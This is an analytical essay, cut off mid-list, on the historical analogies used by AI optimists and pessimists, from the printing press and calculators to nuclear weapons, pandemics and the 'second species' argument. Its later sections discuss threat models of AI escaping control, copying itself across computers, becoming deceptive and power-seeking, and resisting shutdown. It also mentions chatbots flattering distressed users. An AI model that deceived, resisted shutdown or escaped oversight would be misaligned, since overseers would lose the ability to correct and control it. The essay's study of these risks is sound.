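# Historical analogies and prior views in the debate over AI risk

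## Which analogies each side uses, and why the pattern matters

People often judge what advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do to humanity by comparing it with something that has already happened. Optimists tend to cite the printing press, electricity and old scares about new inventions, while those who fear AI tend to cite nuclear weapons, pandemics, dangerous animals and what humans did to other primates.

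Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, uses the history of printing to address whether people should welcome or fear machines that rival human intelligence. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he grants that the press contributed to the Wars of Religion and spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He writes that anyone replaying history would still accept the printing press "in a heartbeat", and concludes that society should "take the plunge" with AI too.

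Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, draws his analogy from gorillas. You On AI's *Stuart Russell* summarizes his "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas and humans split about ten million years ago. The human branch became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on human choices. Russell argues that if humans build something more intelligent than themselves, they put themselves in the gorillas' position. His comparison doesn't rely on facts about any particular AI system, so people who agree on every technical detail could still disagree about the outcome.

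### The pattern and its exceptions

On the hopeful side, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ranked AI "on par with electricity and microchips" in an essay his firm published in June 2023, as Guzman reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (2023). The essay also puts fear of AI among the moral panics that, in his account, greeted every important technology from electric lighting to the Internet. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in 2023 that AI would bring "a new renaissance for humanity", much as the printing press had, according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. After leaving Meta, he compared AI to printing again at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, where he likened those who would restrict open AI models to the Catholic Church and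 the Ottoman Empire, which had resisted printing (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*).

On the fearful side, prominent researchers and executives signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, compared AI in April 2025 to a tiger cub that is cute now but may be deadly when grown (Nolan, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, 2025). By June 2026 he was speaking of new beings that would soon be much smarter than humans (Lichtenberg, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, 2026). In February 2026, Russell called the race between AI companies "Russian roulette" (Bove, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, 2026). Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence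 Research Institute, draws his central analogy from evolution, which selected apes for reproductive success but produced humans who mostly aim at other things.

There are plenty of exceptions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised an "unimaginably great" future in a 2021 essay quoted in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), but in 2023 he and his colleagues proposed an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes that proposal alongside calls for an AI effort like the Manhattan Project, which treat the bomb program as a model to copy. Hinton has a hopeful comparison as well as the tiger cub. He argued in December 2025 that an AI with something like maternal instincts would not choose to stop caring about humans, just as most mothers would not switch off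 their own instincts if they could (Zhao, 2025). Russell uses an everyday technology as a warning. In an interview summarized by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, he likens today's AI models to early brewing, which worked although nobody knew why.

Nobody has measured well how general the pattern is. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small. One of the studies it reviews, by Fast and Horvitz, mapped keywords and sentiment in 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about loss of control alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. This mapping is not a count of which past cases the worried and the hopeful cite. The examples above are therefore a selection, and a determined reader could assemble a more mixed one.

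### Basic terms

The *source* of an analogy is the known case someone reasons from, such as the printing press, and the *target* is the case they apply it to, here AI. A *reassuring analogy* is one used to argue that AI will probably turn out well or prove manageable. An *alarming analogy* is one used to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe or end human control. The labels describe how someone uses a source, not the source itself, as Altman's nuclear watchdog and Russell's brewers show.

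A *reference class* is the set of past cases a person uses to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case, and the *base rate* is how often that outcome occurred within the set. An insurer pricing a policy for a new driver, for example, might use drivers of the same age as the reference class. Nobody has settled which reference class AI belongs to. Andreessen places it among the important technologies of the last century and a half. Hinton has challenged listeners to name one case in which a dumber thing controlled a smarter one, according to Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, so he places it among encounters between unequal minds.

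It also matters which outcome a person counts. Andreessen's claim that every important technology was met with a panic gives a base rate for panics. To infer much about danger from that history, he also needs to know how often the technology then proved harmless.

A *prior view* is what a person believed about AI risk before considering a given analogy. The gorilla analogy may do little or nothing to change the mind of someone who already thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, as may the printing press analogy for someone who already thinks it likely. When a person cites an analogy that matches their view, observers can't tell from that alone how much of the view the person already held.

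### What people use an analogy for

The most modest use of an analogy is to illustrate an idea. Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub illustrates how something can be harmless when small and dangerous when grown. The analogy works if the listener understands that idea, even if AI turns out to be nothing like a tiger.

People also use analogies to suggest hypotheses, which they then have to examine on their own merits. Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and much of what she found useful in them was of this kind. One of the works, by Stafford and colleagues, took from the nuclear arms race the idea that each side's search for security can endanger both, and combined it with features of patent races, where being first is rewarded and nobody knows how far ahead the others are. In the resulting model of a technology race, spending on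 safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Few people would guess this from Cold War history alone. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and a critic who thinks AI is quite unlike a bomb still has to address them. Hatz also argues that differences between the two fields can be instructive, since we can learn from finding out why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

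The most demanding use is to support a conclusion, that is, to offer the source as a reason to think something true of the target. Here the resemblance has to hold in whatever respects made the source turn out as it did. Cowen's post draws two conclusions from the printing press, and they do not stand equally firm. He argues that nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw what the press would do, and that nobody today can foresee what AI will do. That much seems to follow from the case fairly naturally, though it would hold just as well for a technology that ended in disaster. His advice to take the plunge leans in part on the press having been worth it, and he knows that only because he lives five centuries later. (He has other reasons too, among them that the old stability is ending anyway and that the United States is ahead.)

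A single remark can serve all of these uses at once, and speakers seldom say which one they intend. A remark that helps listeners picture a danger can easily make them feel they have seen evidence for it.

### How wide the choice is

In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI collected 55 analogies and frames for AI from expert, policy and public debate. He sorts them under five themes and notes what each brings to policymakers' attention. The pairs below come from his list.

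| Theme | Two of the frames | What each brings to the fore |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Alien; trick | Incomprehensible or deceptive behavior; exaggerated claims |
| How it works | Agent; pattern-matcher | Response to goals and incentives; mimicry without understanding |
| How people relate to it | Tool; humanity's successor | Reliability and engineering; duties on the scale of human history |
| What people use it for | The new electricity; strategic asset like nuclear weapons | Effects across all industries; arms races and proliferation |
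| Its side effects | Pollutant of society; revolutionary technology | Decay of online information; change as large as the Industrial Revolution |

Many of the 55 are descriptions more than historical comparisons, so they include fewer than 55 past cases. There are still many such cases, and they have conflicting implications. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* contrasts "black box", which implies that nobody can see how a system works, with "organism", which implies that researchers can study its development and behavior as biologists would. *Analysis of key AI analogies* compares seven popular analogies, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear fission, and finds no precedent that closely matches AI across the 50 or more features that matter for governing it.

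Maas holds that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable to some purpose or set of values. This is reasonable when an analogy helps a regulator notice a problem, but too lenient when someone uses one to support a forecast, since the forecast can turn out to be wrong.

### Three explanations of the pattern

Each camp may favor its analogies because they shaped its members' views in the first place. One student might hear the gorilla comparison, find it compelling and become worried about AI, while another might read a history of printing and not worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people attribute minds to AI, cites work in which metaphors influence policy preferences. It also reports the researcher Melanie Mitchell's warning that phrases such as "alien intelligence" can mislead scientists as well as the public.

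People may also start with a view and pick the analogy that suits it. Lawsuits are the clearest example. In the copyright cases against the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which Maas describes, the plaintiffs called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that hold compressed copies of artists' work. Others replied that such a program is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps no copy. The plaintiffs had taken a side before they chose the collage comparison. Public debate about AI is less openly partisan than a lawsuit, but people with settled opinions can choose their analogies the same way.

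The remaining possibility is that a third factor produces both a person's view of AI risk and their choice of analogies. The best candidate is whether they see AI as a tool or as an agent. Andreessen, quoted in Fortune (2023), has said that AI will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Someone who thinks this will naturally look for precedents among machines, while Hinton, who speaks of AIs as beings, will look for them among animals.

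Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers some evidence for this. Field sent a survey to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 replied. Respondents who agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that people exaggerate the catastrophic risks and can always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation tended to be more concerned about catastrophe. Field says the first group sees AI as comparable to other software, and the second sees it as comparable to a species. But none of the survey's nine statements concerned a historical comparison, so linking these groups to analogies with printing presses and gorillas is only a plausible inference.

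LeCun doesn't fit the division well. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, and he favors systems that pursue objectives under built-in guardrails. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks his position into its premises, he is reassured because he thinks the desire to dominate is a trait of social species and engineers have little reason to build it in. He seems more concerned with what an agent would want than with whether AI is one.

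Training could also be a common cause, though Hinton and LeCun, who both won the Turing Award and made their names in the same field, disagree completely. Hinton has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, adding that he is "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini, who repeat his remark, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on assumptions about history and technological change than on technical knowledge. Money could be another common cause. Andreessen accuses some of those who warn about AI of seeking regulation that would shut out their competitors, and his own firm invests in AI companies.

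A correlation between people's analogies and their risk estimates cannot show which of these accounts is right. Suppose a researcher asks 100 people for a comparison and a risk estimate, and 40 cite the printing press and call the risk low, 40 cite gorillas and call it high, and 20 give a mixture. We would expect this result if the analogies formed people's views, if people chose analogies to fit their views, or if a belief about tools and agents produced both. Field's data have the same problem. The least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety research, which might mean that reading it makes people worry or that worried people read it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, which people who are already concerned are presumably more likely to join.

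Separating these accounts requires changing one thing and observing the others. If the analogy comes first, telling a randomly chosen half of a group about the gorillas should raise their risk estimates above the other half's. If the view comes first, the story should have little effect on estimates, but people whose estimates change for another reason, such as a new technical result, should then change their analogies too. If the two have a common cause, the link between analogy and estimate should weaken or disappear among people who agree about tools and agents. All three can also be at work at once, in one person or in different people.

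Which of these explanations dominates matters in practice, because the comparisons reach people in power quickly. Fisher and Severini recount that less than two weeks after the May 2023 statement, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, repeated the experts' comparison of AI with nuclear war, urged the world to take their warning seriously and proposed steps toward global governance. If analogies form opinions, a misleading one can do real damage when leaders adopt it, and correcting it does some good. If opinions select the analogies, a critic who refutes the comparison with nuclear war should expect the other side to switch to another analogy, such as the tiger cub. If both follow from a belief about what kind of thing AI is, it would be more useful to argue about whether AI systems will have goals of their own, and what those goals would be.

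## The case from past technologies that turned out well

People who offer reassuring analogies usually give several, such as the printing press, trains, telephones and television, because the argument relies on repetition. The argument is an induction from past cases. People feared one invention after another, but the fears mostly came to nothing and societies adapted, so new fears should be discounted too.

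The best-known evidence offered for this case is the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper stories about the dangers of new inventions. According to an essay in Daily Maverick, the archive covers typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, along with warnings about AI that go back to the 1950s. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019), which attacks the project, quotes the question that motivates it: "Why can't we trust our own history?"

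Spelled out, the induction has four premises:

1. Most important technologies frightened people when they were new.
2. Most of those fears turned out to be wrong.
3. They turned out wrong because people had the time and the means to adapt.
4. AI resembles the earlier technologies in whatever made the fears wrong.

Old clippings show only that people were afraid. Showing that their fears were wrong requires stating each fear as a definite claim, checking what happened, and including the inventions whose critics were right, which collections of amusing mistakes tend to leave out. The claim about adaptation requires an account of how people adapted and how long they had. The claim that AI resembles the earlier cases needs the most support, because it requires both some idea of why the earlier fears were wrong and a reason to expect the same of AI.

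### Electricity and the time to adapt

The fullest account of adaptation is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet and count both as "normal", so the word doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, a tendency they see in both hopeful and fearful forecasts.

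In their account a technology passes through several stages before it changes society much, and each stage has its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products on it, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People learn to use the products, perhaps to make simple apps of their own. Finally organizations, laws and habits change to fit, which in software might mean programs tailored to each user. (The examples come from slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference under the same title.)

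Their main example is the replacement of steam by electricity in factories. A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electric motors came on the market in the 1880s, many owners replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. The technology publisher O'Reilly recounts that early electrification gave them little advantage. The large gains arrived only in the 1920s, after engineers had given each machine its own small motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, and after owners had rebuilt their factories and retrained their workers. A better motor in 1890 would not have shortened the wait by much, because the delay came mostly from redesigning factories and retraining workers.

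Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. They think companies will need decades to rethink the software they run on, however fast AI itself improves. Air traffic control, they note, still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the plain drawbacks of not modernizing it. Narayanan's slides cite an early estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. An IMF article (2025) similarly argues that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing in the economy, but that its full impact will take time. Bhide (2024), who wrote a book on how innovations develop, makes a related argument against people who compare AI with nuclear annihilation. He argues that transformative technologies, from steam engines to mRNA vaccines, emerge gradually as many people overcome problems that nobody anticipated, rather than appearing suddenly.

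In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption makes AI safer. In their view, both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Deployment takes years, so companies, regulators and users get many chances to steer its effects. They apply this argument even to an AI that improves its own design, because many of the limits on its power would lie outside the system, and it could not remove them by redesigning itself.

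This argument holds only if AI does little harm before it is widely adopted. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in relative isolation in its own lab. An electric motor on a workbench in 1885 could harm hardly anyone until somebody built a factory around it. A capable AI system with an internet connection might do harm while its developers are still testing it, and slow adoption by everyone else would not delay that harm.

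Narayanan and Kapoor don't really base their safety case on the analogy with electricity, though readers often assume they do. In the *guide* they write that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. Their safety case starts from the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They then argue that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment, the problem of giving it goals that match human ones, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The history of factories is not evidence for or against that claim, because electric motors have no goals of their own.

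Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's critics question the word "normal". *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but says this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* goes further and suggests that the view, as Narayanan explains it, seems to allow for AI to improve steadily over a few decades until it can replace humans in much of what they do. If so, a person could accept the whole forecast and still be very worried. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant "mundane or predictable", and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

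They also limit how far ahead their argument applies. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They do not claim to know what comes after the advanced AI they describe. That is reasonable, but it means the comparison with electricity offers little comfort to someone who fears that later period.

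### Calculators in the classroom

The calculator is a more modest example than electricity, but researchers tested the fear about it. Many parents and teachers worried that children who used calculators would never learn to calculate, a claim that can be tested by giving calculators to some classes and not to others.

An early review by Marilyn Suydam, mostly of elementary school studies, found that students who used calculators did better in 43 comparisons and worse in five. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 79 research reports. Calculators improved students' basic skills in every grade except the fourth, where steady use seemed to set average students back. Students who used calculators also had better attitudes toward mathematics and more confidence in their ability to do it.

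Ellington (2000) updated this work in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, using 53 studies and 307 measures of effect. When students could use calculators in the test, their skills improved in all grades and at all levels of ability. In tests without calculators, which show whether students have come to depend on them, low-ability students in every grade and average students in high school still improved. The operational skills of high-ability students, and of average students up to eighth grade, did not change. In a 2003 article covering 54 studies, she reached much the same conclusions.

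Ellington's analysis is not a fully independent check, because she modeled it on Hembree's and Dessart supervised her dissertation. She had too little data to say whether students kept their skills over time or could transfer them to new kinds of problems. The results also come from classes that added calculators to traditional teaching, where students presumably still learned arithmetic on paper.

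So the fear of calculators proved wrong where ordinary lessons continued, and that condition matters when applying the case to AI. A school deciding what to do about chatbots might conclude from it that a new tool does little damage as long as those lessons go on. The school would learn less about what happens when the tool can do the whole assignment and the lessons stop.

### Why the fears keep coming back

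*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), by Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offers a general explanation of such fears. It opens with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. Many of them, she wrote, consumed these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The number of radios Americans owned had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. Today, many parents would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays instead of using their phones.

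Orben named her cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill forever. It begins when a technology spreads quickly, often among children, and people blame it for an existing social problem. In the 1950s, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Politicians then take up the cause, because standing up for children wins them headlines, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists lack a shared theory of how such technologies affect people, so they start from scratch. They first ask whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only later get to better questions about which children, which content and how much. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives, the public starts worrying about that instead, and the cycle starts again. In the case of comics, legislators passed restrictions,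 but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

Optimists have used this research. Future, a magazine published by Andreessen's firm, described the cycle and cited Orben's finding that technology use accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in young people's emotional well-being, about as much as eating potatoes does. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a preprint on psychologists' fear of technology, makes the induction explicit and claims that history has repeatedly shown early concerns about a technology to be exaggerated once it comes into mass use.

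But Orben's account supports the induction less than it seems to. In her telling, people mostly stopped worrying about radio, comics and television because something newer had come along, not because evidence had settled their fears. A reader of old headlines can't tell whether a fear was disproved or just dropped. The calculator studies are valuable because they clearly disproved a fear, and few other studies have.

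Orben also writes that inventors will sooner or later produce technologies that really are harmful, and she faults the cycle for leaving researchers too slow to spot them. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, people have built so much around it that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. This is a problem for the view that slow adoption leaves time to adapt, because while a technology is still easy to change, people don't know what needs changing.

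Andreessen, whose a16z essay relies on the Pessimists Archive for its history of moral panics, is more careful with that history than some of his critics acknowledge. He grants that many technologies led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't mean there is nothing to be concerned about. He objects that panic inflates a possibly legitimate concern until people can no longer deal with it sensibly. *The techno-optimist's fallacy* criticizes a cruder position, that worrying about new technology is never a good idea, and attributes it to his later "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the legal scholar Simon Chesterman calls the manifesto's outlook Panglossian, or blindly optimistic.

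Andreessen uses a different argument to dismiss the fear that AI will kill people. He calls that fear a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, and it has not gone through billions of years of evolution that would make it fight for survival. Whether he is right about this does not depend on how the old panics turned out.

### How much a run of failed fears can show

If every important technology causes a panic, then a panic is no evidence about whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose that 10 out of 100 important technologies are dangerous and that all 100 cause a panic. Someone who learns that people are panicking about one of the 100 should still put its chance of being dangerous at 10%. Statisticians express this with a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Here the ratio is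 1, because a panic is equally likely whether or not the technology is dangerous. The history is therefore a good reason not to become alarmed merely because other people are, but it is no reason to think AI safer than one did before hearing about the panic. A panic would be evidence of safety only if harmless technologies caused panics more often than harmful ones do, and nobody in this debate has shown that.

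An optimist can reply that the outcomes are what count, and that they have been good. This is a better argument, but a long list of good outcomes is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose people feared 50 technologies and none came close to destroying civilization. A standard rule of thumb when there have been no failures is to divide three by the number of cases, which gives a 95% confidence upper limit on the chance that the next one fails. Here the limit is 6%, assuming the next technology is just like the others. Many people who worry about AI would consider a 6% risk high enough to justify their concern.

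The assumption that AI is like these earlier technologies is harder to defend. Most of the fears in this section concerned children's minds, and many others concerned jobs. The fear at issue with AI is that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Radio could not have caused that, so its harmlessness is very little evidence that AI won't. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes the broader objection that we live in a clearly unprecedented time, so nobody can confidently expect an artificial mind to follow past examples. That seems too strong, because every invention is unprecedented in some way and engineers still learn a great deal from old accidents. The objection is better when it is based on the difference that matters here, which is that the earlier technologies did not pursue goals.

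Some of the fears were correct. Public health researchers warned in the 1920s against adding lead to gasoline, but companies sold leaded gasoline for decades, exposing generations of children to a metal that damages the brain. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* retells old scares that now seem funny, but concludes that most inventions had both good and bad results and that regulators should concentrate on specific effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health had surprised most observers. If people are bad at predicting which harms will come, many of their fears will prove wrong, but that doesn't mean the total harm will be small.

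When a technology turned out well, the people who worried about it often deserve some of the credit. Electric lighting is on Andreessen's list of technologies that caused a panic. In 1889 a lineman died on the overhead wires in Manhattan in front of a crowd, and after the outcry the city had dangerous lines torn down and pushed the companies to put them underground. Fear helped make electricity safer, so its later safety isn't evidence that the fear was unfounded. The same may be true of other cases in which "societies adapted". Adaptation includes inspections, lawsuits and safety laws, which people seldom pursue unless something scares them. Dismissing every new fear could therefore weaken the process that made earlier fears look unfounded.

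An opposite archive would also be easy to assemble. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that history is full of experts who declared flight or spaceflight impossible, and that the *New York Times* printed a retraction on the subject while the Apollo 11 astronauts were on their way to the moon. History is also full of experts who promised that flying cars and moon bases were about to arrive. These experts were wrong about whether a technology would come, not about whether it would be dangerous, but someone could also fill a website with confident assurances that lead, asbestos and cigarettes were safe, and its readers would come away with the opposite rule of thumb.

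### What the optimists can answer

An optimist can accept most of this and pick better precedents. SE Gyges's 2026 essay *Against Doom & Pause AI* compares AI with sciences such as physics and biology instead of with radios and calculators. Gyges argues that AI is "dangerous in the same way those fields are dangerous but perhaps more so", and that people should manage it much as they manage other sciences and engineering projects. This analogy is stronger than the usual reassuring ones because it includes cases in which the danger was real. Gyges concedes that it is imperfect, since AI has no real equivalent of uranium or smallpox samples, which authorities can lock up.

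Gyges also responds to the worry about loss of control with facts about AI rather than history. Much of the older worry was about a program in someone's basement that would rapidly make itself more intelligent. Today's AI needs so much electricity and computing power that a runaway system could not start there, and outsiders need to watch perhaps five companies instead of thousands of places. Gyges adds that language models can now grasp what people mean and prefer, which computers could not do ten years ago.

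These considerations are relevant but incomplete. Knowing which five companies to watch helps only if someone watches them and has the power to step in, and Gyges doubts that society is good at governing itself. A system that understands what people want may still not be disposed to do it. Gyges calls the energy argument the weakest, because future algorithms or computers might be far more efficient, which would make fast growth a concern.

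Narayanan and Kapoor have an answer to the point about worriers, since they present normal technology as a prescription as well as a prediction. Their *guide* recommends resilience, so that institutions can respond quickly to harms nobody foresaw. They also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents cross thresholds that matter in the real world. They therefore redirect fear, more than they discount it, toward what people do with AI after its release. Whether that focus is right depends on whether a system could escape control before release, and on that question they rely on their claim that control is not especially hard.

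Both Andreessen and Gyges complain that people who predict doom never say what would prove them wrong. Andreessen asks what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know they were entering a danger zone. The demand is fair, and Gyges meets it for the less worried side by listing technical claims that would give more cause for worry if they proved false. Someone who relies only on the record of failed fears has a harder time meeting it, because that record would be unbroken until the first fear came true.

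## The case from weapons, pathogens, invaders and other primates

Someone who fears AI needs a mechanism, a process that has done great harm before and could operate again with AI. They don't need a long run of cases, because humanity might not recover from the first truly bad one. The four usual sources supply different mechanisms. Nuclear weapons show how rivals can build a technology even though it threatens everyone. Pandemics show how a harm that copies itself can spread faster than people can stop it. Invasive species, such as rabbits in Australia, show how a newcomer with few natural enemies can spread until nobody can remove it. The fate of other primates shows how a less capable species comes to live at the mercy of a more capable one.

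These four claims are largely independent. Someone who thinks AI will always be a tool can accept the nuclear comparison, because a bomb is a tool, but has to reject the comparison with gorillas. Refuting one claim doesn't refute the others, and a speaker who mentions nuclear war and pandemics together has made two claims that need separate support.

### Nuclear weapons and rivalry

The nuclear argument is more about the builders than about what they build. Several rivals might each prefer a world in which nobody has the weapon. But none can be sure the others will hold back, and being the only one without it seems worst, so they all build it.

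One company's caution achieves little if its competitors continue. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company quits, the risk falls only to about 7.8%, and that company gives up its share of the profits.

A nuclear missile, however, has no goals and stays in its silo until a person launches it, so the history of nuclear weapons can't support a prediction that machines will escape human control. It can inform only predictions about what people will do with AI and how they will compete over it.

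In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) doubts that competition would lead to disaster. He argues that governments, whether hostile or friendly, want powerful AI but not AI that might turn on its makers. He adds that competition often makes products safer. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Nuclear power also became very safe, largely because the public was afraid of radiation.

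The reply is that a race can end badly without anyone wanting a dangerous AI, if each competitor just tests a little less than it otherwise would. Boudry grants that developers may be tempted to do this. Stuart Russell also reads the history of nuclear power differently. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he writes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely curtailed the industry. From 1991 to 2010 it added about a tenth as much capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl.

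Both accounts can be true. Airlines and power companies became safer partly by learning from crashes and meltdowns, which they could do because those accidents left nearly everyone in the world alive. The disagreement is about whether the first serious AI accident would also leave people able to learn from it.

Nuclear history is also an awkward model for reducing the risk from AI. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected that the great powers signed treaties only after building plenty of weapons, and were left with arsenals that could still destroy the world. If the danger with AI begins when somebody builds the system, a treaty signed afterwards would come too late.

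### Pandemics and invasive species

In an epidemic, much of the damage comes from delay. Suppose infections double every three days and a government needs 30 days to organize a response. By then cases have doubled ten times, to 1,024 times the original number, and measures that would have ended the outbreak on the first day are far too weak. Software can spread much faster than a disease. If an AI system could copy itself from computer to computer and do harm on each, the people fighting it might face the same problem in hours instead of weeks.

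The invasive-species argument is that an invader can spread slowly and still take over permanently if nothing in its new home keeps its numbers down. Few writers seem to apply this comparison to AI systems themselves. Ben Werdmuller (2024), in *Generated content is an invasive species in the online ecosystem*, applies it to what they produce. He endorses an argument that generated images will outcompete human art on social media through sheer volume. But unlike invasive species, these images don't reproduce themselves, and the people and companies who post them could post fewer.

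Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024) that AI meets the conditions for natural selection, which would make both biological comparisons apply to AI systems. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection requires only three conditions: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more survival and reproduction than others. Hendrycks argues that models differ from one another and that people adopt some more widely than others. Developers pass on a model's traits when they copy it, adapt it to a new purpose or reuse its design, and models can also learn behavior from other models.

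Hendrycks adds that competition has been eroding the creators' control. Engineers once hand-designed the features a system used, then let it learn them from labeled examples, and later from raw data. He describes this trend as leading to systems that improve themselves. In a paper that Boudry quotes, he predicts that companies and governments will adopt whichever agents are most effective, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

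Boudry replied to that paper with Simon Friederich, a philosopher who is more worried about AI than he is. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs do too. Breeders chose which dogs would reproduce, and most breeds became gentle because people wanted gentle dogs. In their view, selection makes creatures selfish only when nobody is choosing which ones reproduce. Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry argues that AI systems are still firmly domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release.

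This is a strong objection to both comparisons. A pathogen succeeds by spreading, regardless of what its host wants, while a company retrains a chatbot that tells users to leave their spouses. Boudry considers even a computer virus a marginal case of natural selection, because a programmer usually wrote it and it often doesn't mutate.

Control over selection is only partial, though. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. Darwin was explaining the power of natural selection, but AI developers have a similar problem to the breeder's, because they select models by how they behave in training and tests. A tendency that appears only in other circumstances could survive a lot of this selection.

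Even when developers control what they select for, they can select for the wrong thing and get a result they don't want. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay mostly hopeful about training, describes chatbots that go along with the delusions of users in psychological distress. It attributes this to a training objective that rewards models for being enjoyable to talk to.

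Boudry concedes that superintelligent AIs might well come to seek dominance and resist being turned off if people ever let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, where the most ruthless survive and reproduce. He and Hendrycks therefore agree about what blind selection would do, but disagree about whether people will keep deciding which systems survive.

The answer may differ from one system to another. A company can shut down a model that runs only in its own data centers. Once it publishes the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. The main natural limit on its spread is then the need for those computers. Gyges's argument that a runaway system could not grow in someone's basement relies on this limit, which is weaker for a system that can earn money, rent computers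 or break into them.

### The argument from other primates

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the primate argument. He argues that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which could do most of what a human mind can, would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic", but often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk.

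Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, named it the "second species" argument and set out four premises about AI. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, begins one step earlier, with animals. Together they give this argument:

1. Humans control the world more than any other species does because they are more intelligent, which lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology.
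2. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale, long-term goals.
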